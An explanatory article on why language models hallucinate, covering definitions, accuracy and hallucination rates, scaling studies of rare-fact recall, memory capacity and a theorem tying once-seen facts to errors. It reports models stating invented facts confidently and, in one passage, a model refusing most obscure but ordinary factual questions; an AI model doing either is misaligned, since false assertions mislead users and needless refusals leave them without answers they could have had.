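# Why larger language models still hallucinate, and which unsupported claims remain after instruction tuning

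## What counts as a hallucination and how it is measured

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. A hallucination is a specific claim that a model states as fact even though it is false or has no support in either the world or the source the model was given. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes a typical case, in which the company's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a colleague's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

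Hallucinations are hard to catch because they read like correct answers. Today's models seldom misspell a word or leave a bracket open, and they write an invented title as fluently as a real one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, but the problem persists in the best systems.

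### From raw text to a chatbot

Development starts with pretraining, in which the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, to give the actual next token a higher probability. The sentences aren't labeled true or false, so the model learns what plausible writing looks like, and a sentence that gives someone the wrong birthday is as plausible as a correct one.

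Scaling means training a model with more parameters, more data and more computation. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for the four GPT-3 models of 2020. The smallest has 350 million parameters and the largest has 175 billion. The largest took nearly 500 times as much computation to train as the smallest, but all four were trained on the same amount of text, 300 billion tokens.

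A pretrained model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. Instruction tuning then trains it to follow requests. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect requests with good answers, some written by people and some chosen from a model's best outputs, and train the model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons. People judge which of several answers is better, a separate reward model learns to predict their judgements, and developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Because the scores are based on raters' preferences, they favour true answers only as far as raters can recognise them.

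### One passage, four kinds of sentence

Suppose a user gives a model this passage and asks it to describe the tower: "Gustave Eiffel's company completed the Eiffel Tower in March 1889, as the entrance to the World's Fair in Paris. The builders used wrought iron."

| The model writes | Compared with the passage | Compared with the world | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tower dates from 1899. | conflicts with it | false | factual error |
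| It stands on the right bank of the Seine. | no support | false (it stands on the left bank) | unsupported claim, false |
| It was the tallest structure in the world until 1930. | no support | true | unsupported claim, true |
| I can't tell from this passage what it cost. | no claim about the tower | no claim about the tower | abstention |

The sentence about the right bank is both an unsupported claim and a factual error, since the facts contradict it. A checker who has only the passage cannot distinguish it from the sentence about 1930, because both go beyond the text and telling them apart requires outside knowledge. Under the definition above, the 1930 sentence is an unsupported claim but not a hallucination, because it is true. Whether a true addition like this is a fault depends on the task. It is welcome in a chat about Paris, but in a summary of a patient's notes it would be a mistake,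 because the reader will assume the notes contain it.

### Why definitions differ

Kees van Deemter examines this difficulty in *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (2024). He compares the existing classifications of hallucination and omission for systems that turn data into text, proposes a logic-based synthesis of them, and argues that all current thinking about hallucination still has gaps. Part of the difficulty is that the term's meaning has changed. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), Liu, Gangal and colleagues trace it to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation then used it for any part of a summary that the document does not support, whether true or not. Once models began to answer questions without a document, the word came to mean a falsehood about the world.

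The same sentence can be a hallucination under one of these usages and not under another. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a passage places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that reply a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a question-answering researcher might call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every evaluator declare in advance what counts as the truth, which part of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence in a conflict. Each claim is then judged true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations. This rule is clear, but it excludes some claims that earlier summarisation researchers would have counted. For example, if the Eiffel passage is the sole authority, the sentence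 about the right bank is "unknown" and therefore not a hallucination.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, measures hallucination against the training data and the user's input, and treats factuality separately. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023 and, after the 2024 Paris games, it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is false but agrees with the training data, so it is not a hallucination under this definition. If a user supplies a document that sets the 2024 games on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document, "Paris" is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

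Researchers also disagree about whether only confident errors count as hallucinations. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* that they should, because a flat assertion, unlike "I'm not sure, but maybe", gives the reader no warning. They found that only 35% of 91 conference papers with "hallucination" in the title defined it this way. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be separated from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two kinds by asking the model the same question in about ten different wordings. If any wording produces the right answer, the model could access the fact but failed to use it. If none does, the fact is probably missing or inaccessible, and better prompting is unlikely to help.

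Some cases are hard to classify under any scheme. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, cites a basketball report in which Marc Gasol leads the Grizzlies with 18 points and "Isaiah Thomas added 15". Thomas did score 15, but for the other team. Reiter would count the sentence as a hallucination because it leads readers to believe something false. He also asks whether an attraction 10 km away is "close", and points out that a false report of vomiting in a doctor's notes does more harm when it concerns the patient than when it concerns the patient's wife, a difference that a count of hallucinations does not capture.

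### Three rates and a hundred questions

Short questions with one right answer avoid most of these problems, which is why much of the evidence on scale comes from them. Each reply is right, wrong or an abstention, and three rates follow:

- accuracy = right ÷ all questions
- error rate = wrong ÷ all questions
- hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions)

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that scores knowledge and guessing separately, defines the hallucination rate as how often a model gives a wrong answer to the questions it does not answer correctly. Those questions include the ones it answers only partly correctly, which the benchmark puts in a separate class from wrong answers.

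| | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Error rate | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 30 | 30 | 40% | 30% | 30 ÷ 60 = 50% |
| Model B | 80 | 18 | 2 | 80% | 18% | 18 ÷ 20 = 90% |

If B is the larger model, then "larger models make fewer errors" and "larger models hallucinate more" are both true of this pair. The error rate equals the share of questions not answered correctly times the hallucination rate, which gives 60% × 50% = 30% for A and 20% × 90% = 18% for B. B is much more likely to guess when it doesn't have the correct answer, but this happens on far fewer questions. If its hallucination rate stayed at 90%, B would make fewer errors than A as long as its accuracy was above two thirds.

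Which rate matters depends on the use. For someone who relies on whatever answers come back, the relevant rate is the share of those answers that are wrong, which is 30 in 70 for A (43%) and 18 in 98 for B (18%). B is riskier for someone who asks about obscure things, where both models are likely to lack the answer. The two hallucination rates are also based on different questions. A's rate covers the 60 questions it could not answer correctly, while B's covers only 20, probably the hardest ones, so comparing the rates does not show how the models would behave if both lacked the same knowledge.

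Real models can differ as sharply. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI reports 22% right, 26% wrong and 52% abstentions for gpt-5-thinking-mini, against 24%, 75% and 1% for the older o4-mini. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its hallucination rate is 99%, compared with 33% for the newer one. Both OpenAI's article and Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination rate" differently, for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is the error rate above. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the error in the dataset itself at about 3%, so a gap of a point or two between models means little.

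Abstentions should be classified as carefully as errors. Zhou and colleagues sorted the replies of models from 2020 to 2023 into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", and found that larger models were right more often. Wrong answers did not become rarer with size, and they made up a steeply rising share of the replies that were not correct. This resembles the pattern of models A and B, except that the error rate did not fall. But "avoidant" included replies that neither answered the question nor admitted ignorance, such as a stray continuation of the prompt, and the untuned models produced many of these. Some of the rise therefore reflects larger models learning to produce replies recognisable as answers.

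To abstain when it should, a model needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Calibration is the agreement between the probability a model gives to an answer and how often such answers are right. Kalai and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. A model can be well calibrated with little knowledge. If its training data did not include a person's birthday, a model that gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1 in 365 is well calibrated, but any date it names will almost always be wrong. A model also doesn't need to be large to be well calibrated. OpenAI gives the example of a small model with no ability in Māori, which can simply decline a question in that language, whereas a model with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

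### Checking long answers claim by claim

A long answer can mix supported and unsupported claims, and so can a single sentence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per ChatGPT sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. It therefore splits each answer into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checks every claim against a source. Models were asked for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. One group of annotators corrected an automatic split into claims, and another set aside the irrelevant claims and checked the rest against Wikipedia. The score is the share of those remaining claims that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT.

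The method assumes that whether a source supports a claim is never debatable, that all claims are equally important, and that the source does not contradict itself. Biographies and Wikipedia come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. Other limits matter more when comparing models. The score measures only precision, so a model can raise it by writing less, and it excludes prompts on which the model abstained. A claim marked "not supported" may also still be true. Min and colleagues examined 30 such claims from PerplexityAI, a chatbot with a search engine. Thirteen contradicted a specific sentence in Wikipedia. Seven could be identified as errors only by reading the whole page, often because it lacked information that should have been there, such as any mention of an actor's donations to charity. Three were annotation mistakes.

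*FActScore*'s method of extracting claims suits only biographies, and later methods changed it. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), SAFE extended the approach to other subjects and added steps to clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and takes neighbouring sentences into account. It is still hard to decide where to split a sentence. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments. If the splitter extracts only the population figure, the year needed to check it is lost. If the splitter keeps the sentence whole, a wrong year makes the entire claim fail. *TriQua* scores the core statement and each qualifier separately, so a wrong year would lose one point out of three.

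Splitting answers into claims is now dependable. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two authors checked 410 automatically extracted claims by hand and found one that misreported the answer it came from and 13 that made no sense without their context. The verdicts on claims are less reliable, at least in specialised fields. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), human judges agreed with VeriScore on scientific claims 69% of the time, and the agreement beyond chance was low (a Cohen's kappa of 0.27, where 1 is perfect). Even these figures may overstate VeriScore's reliability, since the judges worked mainly from the search results it had retrieved. A difference of a few points between two models on such a test is weak evidence unless the study also had people check the verdicts.

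### The two claims

The claim about scale is that larger models write more coherently and answer more factual questions correctly, but still produce false or unsupported statements. Testing this requires models of different sizes with otherwise similar training, and separate counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. As model B shows, a fall in the error rate alone would not refute the claim. A large model that reliably abstained on questions it could not answer correctly would be strong evidence against it.

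The claim about tuning is that it removes many plain factual errors but leaves statements that go beyond the evidence and are harder to notice. The cleanest test compares the same model before and after instruction tuning, as OpenAI could do with InstructGPT, an early model it tuned to follow requests. Short factual questions are of limited use for this test because they don't come with a source to check the answer against. The test has to check each statement against the document or citation that is supposed to support it, and count unsupported statements even when they happen to be true.

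## Recall of rare facts in small and large models

Larger models answer more factual questions correctly, and much of the gain comes from rarer facts. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of trivia questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned the pair, and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. People given the background text did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder. To test whether the documents were the cause, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had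 lost many documents.

Accuracy also improved with model size, but slowly. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose linearly with the logarithm of their size. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, over five million times as many as the largest BLOOM model.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) were more pessimistic in *When Not to Trust Language Models*. They wrote 14,000 questions about people, places and works of widely varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Some of those right answers were probably guesses, since a person's name often reveals their nationality. Two experiments from 2026 cover a much wider range of model sizes and show gains on rare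 facts as well.

### Scholarly references from 38 models

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics form six groups of four, each ordered from broad to narrow. The education group runs from "Education", with 5.9 million works in the scholarly database OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32.

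An automated checker called SourceVerify searched several indexes for each reference and compared the title, identifier, authors, year and venue with what it found. Each field scored +1 if it matched, −1 if it was contradicted and 0 if it was unconfirmed, with partial credit for near matches. The reference's authenticity was the weighted average of these scores, or zero if the average was negative. A language model then rated the reference's relevance to the topic as 0, 0.5 or 1. Multiplying authenticity by relevance gave a quality score between 0 and 1.

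Smith co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors checked the tool against human judgement. It agreed with people on 94% of 301 ratings. In all 17 disagreements, it had failed to confirm a real paper, so its mistakes lower the scores.

The law that Smith and colleagues fitted is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters in billions. S is the number of works OpenAlex lists on the topic, which stands in for how often the topic appears in the training data. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constants α and β set how strongly quality depends on size and on coverage, and γ shifts the whole curve. The fit used 16 dense models (models that use all their parameters for every token) with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and gave α = 1.48, β = 0.46 and γ = −5.19. Putting two model sizes and two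 topics into the formula gives these predictions:

| | Climate change (1.2 million works) | School dropout prevention in rural areas (32 works) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion parameters | 0.81 | 0.35 |

With these constants, a model needs about twice as many parameters to do equally well on a topic with a tenth of the coverage, because 10^(0.46/1.48) is about 2.

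Model size alone explains 42% of the variance across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding coverage raises this to about 60%. Fits within single model families explain 74–94%, but each fit includes only three to six models, and a line through three points often fits well by chance.

Smith and colleagues explain the curve by interference between stored facts. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space of N dimensions. When there are more facts than dimensions, the directions overlap, so reading out one fact also picks up a little of the others as noise. Two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√N, so a larger network has less noise. Each repetition of a fact in training strengthens that fact's signal. Recall works when the signal exceeds the noise, so a small model can recall only common facts, while a large one can also recall rarer ones. This account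 motivated the formula but does not prove it, and other mechanisms could also produce an S-shaped curve.

The larger version of Llama 3.1 correctly recalled less-cited papers than the smaller one. The median recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the version with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the version with 405 billion. The smallest models often filled in a template. For example, Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters gave nine political science references, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy* with different years. Larger models more often named a real paper but got a detail wrong. SourceVerify could not verify 42% of the references from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 13% of those from the 405-billion-parameter one.

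These errors came from a prompt that required ten references and allowed no commentary. The models returned 8,913 of the 9,120 references requested. The experiment therefore measures recall when a model has to answer, and it does not show whether larger models would decline more often if the prompt allowed it.

The largest model tested, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic, or about 33 trillion using the rounded constants above. Both figures extrapolate far beyond the largest model in the fit, which had 405 billion parameters.

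### Fourteen hundred questions in seven tiers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 short questions with definite answers, such as the year a museum opened. About a quarter of them name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of obscurity using six reference models, ranging from a half-billion-parameter model to Gemini 3.1 Pro. For example, a question belongs to the third tier if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six models answers correctly.

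The score is the share of questions answered correctly, averaged over the tiers, with half credit for naming only a researcher's field. A refusal and a wrong answer both score zero. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added 15.9 percentage points, and size explained 91% of the variance. The gain differed greatly between tiers:

| Tier (1 = best known) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
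|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points gained per tenfold increase in size | 7 | 14 | 28 | 30 | 22 | 8 | 2 |

Even small models answer most of the first-tier questions correctly, which leaves little room to improve. On the seventh tier, the median score was about 8%, and the best models reached 22–28%. Some of the correct answers there were lucky guesses, and nine of the questions turned out to be too easy for the tier.

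The test's design partly explains the straight line. The reference models are spread fairly evenly over the logarithm of size, and each tier started with the same number of questions, so a tenfold increase in size should let a model pass roughly the same number of additional tiers, whatever the starting size. But SimpleQA, whose questions Li did not choose, gives a similar result, with size explaining 90% of the variance in scores across the ten open models with published scores. Kandpal and colleagues had also found a straight line, using questions from an existing dataset.

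Li then asked whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models clearly perform better on reasoning tests. One published estimate is that the size needed for a given level of capability halves about every three and a half months. If factual recall followed the same trend, scores on Li's questions would rise by about 1.3 points a month at fixed size. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, they rose by 0.13 points a month (95% interval −0.04 to 0.33). Scores on GPQA Diamond, a hard science test that needs reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month. The data are consistent with a slow improvement in factual recall, up to about 4 points a year, but not with one nearly as fast as the improvement in reasoning.

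Li's explanation is that a general method can replace many separate examples, while nobody can work out the founding year of an obscure college from other knowledge. If the year could be any between 1500 and 2025, it takes about 9 bits to record, however clever the model is. (A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options.)

How models responded when they lacked an answer depended more on the developer than on size. On the three hardest tiers, the hallucination rate was 89–97% for Google's smaller Gemma models and averaged 11% for Anthropic's Claude models. The rate also fell sharply within one company, from at least 98% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to 3–4% for the later small versions of GPT-5.

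Li also ran the calculation backwards to estimate the sizes of closed models, but those estimates deserve little weight. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. The LessWrong post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* questioned that figure. The revised version puts it at about 4.7 trillion, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The result for open models doesn't depend on these estimates, because the sizes of open models are public.

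### How much a model can store

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured storage directly by training small models on invented biographies whose information content they knew exactly. Each biography gave a person a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. Specifying one of 200 equally likely birth cities takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and a whole biography takes 47.6 bits, not counting the name. Models that saw each fact 1,000 times in training stored about 2 bits per parameter, across a wide range of sizes and designs. With 100 exposures, they stored about 1 bit per parameter.

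Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so any success at predicting them must come from memory. They enlarged the dataset until the amount memorised stopped growing, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A similar experiment with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits per parameter. The number of bits per parameter depends on the data and the training, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

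At 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 16 to 29 billion bits. Dividing by 47.6 gives the number of invented biographies that would fit:

| Conditions | Bits per parameter | 8 billion parameters | 80 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit measured on random strings | 3.6 | 605 million people | 6.05 billion people |
| Each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 336 million | 3.36 billion |
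| Each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 168 million | 1.68 billion |
| Seen 100 times, among seven times as much useless text | 0.05 | 8.4 million | 84 million |

The last row uses another result from Allen-Zhu and Li, who found that the capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 when seven eighths of the training text was junk. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a Wikipedia page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. All of these figures are optimistic for a real chatbot, which also needs parameters for grammar, reasoning and other languages.

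Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a 7-billion-parameter model can store 14 billion bits of knowledge, at 2 bits per parameter, which is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. Far larger models still get obscure facts wrong, so total capacity can't be the whole explanation. The drop from the second row to the last suggests that recall also depends on how often a fact appears and how much other text competes with it.

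### Why some facts are always missing

A model ten times larger has roughly ten times the storage but scores only about 16 points higher on Li's test, because a few facts appear very often in text and an enormous number appear rarely. Smith and colleagues estimated from 65,026 concepts in OpenAlex that the frequency of the k-th most common concept is proportional to k^(−1.23).

Suppose the same rule holds for an unlimited number of facts, and a model stores the most common ones first. If it stores a million facts, 3.7% of all mentions concern facts it lacks. The share is 2.2% with ten million facts and 1.3% with a hundred million. Each tenfold increase removes about 41% of the remainder, so it never reaches zero. The missing facts probably matter more to users than these percentages suggest, because people tend to ask about things they don't already know, which are more often obscure.

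Even well-known subjects have rare facts. For entities with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, Li found that models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47%. For entities with articles in at most five editions, the figures were 30% and 26%. Thousands of pages may name a famous bridge, while few give the year it opened. Years are also easy to invent, and models gave wrong answers to 37–47% of questions about founding years, compared with under 1% of questions about capitals.

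Some facts are too rare for a model's storage capacity to matter much. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had to see each fact 1,000 times to store 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, but many real facts appear only a few times, or once. The share of facts that appear only once is called the singleton rate. A larger model may learn from fewer repetitions, but no model can recall a fact its training data never contained.

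### Coverage, training and size

The number of works on a topic is only a rough guide to what a model saw in training, and Smith and colleagues had no access to the training data of any model they tested. A topic with more papers also gives a model both more material to learn from and more correct answers to choose from. Any ten of 5.9 million works would do for "Education", but OpenAlex lists only 32 on rural school dropout, so ten good references would be nearly a third of them. Some of the gap between 0.90 and 0.43 may therefore come from the narrower choice. The retraining experiment by Kandpal and colleagues avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that exposure in training matters.

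Developers also change more than size between models, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.32 in the reference experiment, while Qwen3 with 8 billion scored 0.05 and Gemma 3 with 27 billion scored 0.22. Two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, versions 3.1 and 3.3, scored 0.61 and 0.45. Training data and later tuning can evidently outweigh a threefold difference in size. Still, the trend over several orders of magnitude is hard to explain without size, especially since it also appears among the BLOOM models, which were all trained on the same text.

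Refusals also distort Li's scores. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51%, and the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73%. On the fifth tier, Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the questions and 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Sonnet 4 may know just as much, but the test gives a refusal zero whether or not the model knew the answer.

### Stored but not recalled

A model may have stored a fact even if it answers a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the original article up to the point where the answer appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable responses were right on either task. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in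 each direction. For example, they might ask where the band Oasis played its first show and, in the other direction, which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model passed all four questions.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning ("thinking"). Larger size mainly improved storage. The share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 23% in the one with 27 billion, while facts that the model had stored but could not recall made up a growing share of the failures.

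Rarity affected recall much more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 85% of the popular ones but only 63% of the rare ones. In models built for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, compared with 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. This difference suggests that thinking mostly helps a model recall facts it has already stored.

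The gap between storage and recall depends partly on the definitions, because storage requires one success out of two and recall requires four out of four. The article text may also help a model guess. Even the least visited Wikipedia pages are well documented compared with many of Li's subjects, such as researchers with a few dozen citations, so near-complete storage of Wikipedia facts is compatible with 8% on Li's seventh tier. This is consistent with Li's comparison of models with and without thinking, in which thinking helped most on the third and fourth tiers and not at all on the seventh, where the models probably had little stored to find.

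## The proof that facts seen once cause errors, and experiments that test it

Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fresh from pretraining usually won't admit when a fact was missing from its training data. If it imitates its training text well, it will state falsehoods about the missing facts. Counting the facts that occur only once in the text gives a rough estimate of how often it will do this. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, so removing false sources would not be enough to prevent hallucination.

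The result appeared in *Nature* in April 2026, following two earlier papers. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) covered models that write statements without a prompt and never abstain. A 2025 OpenAI paper, by the same four authors as the *Nature* article, extended this to models that receive prompts and can answer "I don't know". It also connected hallucination to the mistakes classifiers make, which researchers have studied for decades.

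### From writing text to judging it

A pretrained model gives every text a probability, the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens. Kalai and colleagues use these probabilities to classify texts as valid or false. Given a finite set of plausible texts, of which V are valid and E are false, their classifier accepts a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, and rejects it otherwise.

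The test of this classifier mixes two sources in equal parts. Half the texts come from the same distribution as the training data, so they are all valid, and the other half are false texts picked at random. The classification error is the share of this mixture that the classifier gets wrong. The generative error is the share of false texts in what the model writes. The first theorem connects the two:

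generative error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ

The factor of two comes from comparing how much each mistake of the classifier adds to the two errors:

- If the classifier accepts a false text, the model must give that text a probability above 1/E. The text's weight in the test is only 1/(2E). The mistake therefore adds at least twice as much to the generative error as to the classification error.
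- If the classifier rejects valid texts that make up a share b of the training distribution, their weight in the test is b/2. A model that imitates its training text well will also produce texts below the threshold about a share b of the time. At most V of those texts are valid, each with a probability of at most 1/E, so valid texts account for no more than V/E. The rest of what the model writes below the threshold is false.

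The term δ measures how imperfectly the model imitates the training distribution. It is the difference between the share of the model's output above the threshold and the share of the training distribution above it.

A made-up example shows how close the bound can be to the actual error. Suppose a body of text mentions the birthdays of 100 people equally often, and a model has learned 80 of them. For the other 20 people, it spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. There are 100 true statements and 36,400 false ones, so the threshold is 1/36,400. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/100, which is above the threshold. Each statement about the other 20 people has a probability of 1/36,500, just below it, so the classifier rejects them all, including 20 true ones. Those 20 make up 10% of the test. δ is zero because the learned birthdays make up 80% of both the text and the model's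 output. The theorem therefore guarantees a generative error of at least 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%. The actual error is 19.9%, slightly below 20% because a random date is right once in 365 times.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

Suppose texts above the threshold make up 80% of the training distribution but only 70% of a model's output. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, then rescaling so that the total is still 1, would bring the model closer to the training distribution and reduce its training loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss as this factor changes. If δ isn't zero, this simple adjustment can still reduce the loss, so a well-trained model should have a small δ.

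A small δ is a weak form of calibration, so it doesn't require knowledge. There is some evidence that pretraining also produces stronger forms. OpenAI reprints measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities matched its accuracy closely after pretraining and less closely after reinforcement learning.

In their lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem on models that never state a falsehood. One model always answers "I don't know". Its classifier rejects nearly every true statement, so twice its classification error is close to 1, but δ is also close to 1 and cancels it. Another model picks a valid statement at random, and both its classification error and its δ are zero. The theorem therefore allows a calibrated model to make no errors if it can tell true statements from false ones.

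### The theorem for arbitrary facts

For some facts, no model can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Kalai and colleagues represent these facts as questions that each have one right answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the answers to other questions. Birthdays come close to this, since knowing a million people's birthdays doesn't help predict another person's. The training data consist of N examples, each pairing a question with either its right answer or "I don't know", which also counts as valid.

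The singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N, the number of examples. If ten sentences give Einstein's birthday seven times and three other birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 3/10, although three of the four distinct facts are singletons.

The singleton rate estimates how often the next question will be one that the training data never answered. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If we remove one of the N examples at random, the singleton rate is the chance that no other example gives the same fact. A new question is in almost the same position as the removed example, so the chance that the training data never answered it is about the same.

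What remains is to show that a classifier can do no better than chance on these unanswered questions. Training reveals nothing about their answers, so, as Kalai and colleagues point out, one can imagine drawing the answers after training has ended. Suppose the classifier accepts m of the 365 dates for some person. It rejects the true date with probability (365 − m)/365, and it accepts an average share m/365 of the false dates. The two add up to 1 whatever m is, and each has half the weight in the test, so the classification error is one half. Doubling it gives an error on almost every unanswered question. With at least 99% probability, the full result is

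error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the number of wrong answers to each question, 364 for a birthday. The table shows the guarantee for a singleton rate of 20% and a perfectly calibrated model (δ = 0):

| Training examples (N) | 2/W | Sampling margin | Guaranteed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 32.9% | none |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 11.8% | 7.7% |
| 100 million | 0.5% | 1.5% | 18.0% |
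| 10 billion | 0.5% | 0.2% | 19.3% |

The theorem guarantees nothing below about 330,000 examples, but models trained on less text don't necessarily make fewer errors, because the third term is only a safety margin against an unlucky sample. Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated model that comes close to the bound by memorising every answer in the data and picking a random date for anyone not in the data. With a hundred million examples, its error rate is at most 20.1%, so the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach is between 18.0% and 20.1%.

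The memorising model answers correctly about every fact it has seen, even those it saw once, and makes errors only about facts it never saw. The theorem uses the number of singletons to estimate how many unseen facts to expect, but the singletons themselves aren't necessarily the facts that a model gets wrong.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't solve the problem either. If 90% of the responses to a certain kind of question in the text are answers and 10% are "I don't know", the memorising model abstains on 10% of the questions it can't answer and guesses on the rest.

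The theorem simplifies reality by assuming that each fact can be worded only one way, that users ask each question as often as it appears in the training text, and that the text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more hallucination when several wordings are possible or the text contains mistakes. Many users also ask obscure questions, which would add to it. The singleton rate of 20% is their illustration, not a measurement of any real training set.

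### Why spelling errors disappear and invented dates remain

Spelling follows patterns that recur throughout the training text. As a model learns them, its error in classifying spellings as correct or incorrect falls towards zero, and the lower bound on its generative error falls too. Larger models and more text both help. For a birthday missing from the text, the classification error remains one half for every model, and the number of parameters doesn't appear in the bound. OpenAI compares the two cases to sorting pet photos, where an algorithm can learn to separate cats from dogs but no algorithm can work out a pet's birthday.

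More text can lower the singleton rate, but only slowly. If facts follow the frequency rule that Smith and colleagues estimated for scholarly concepts, each tenfold increase in text lowers the rate by about 35%.

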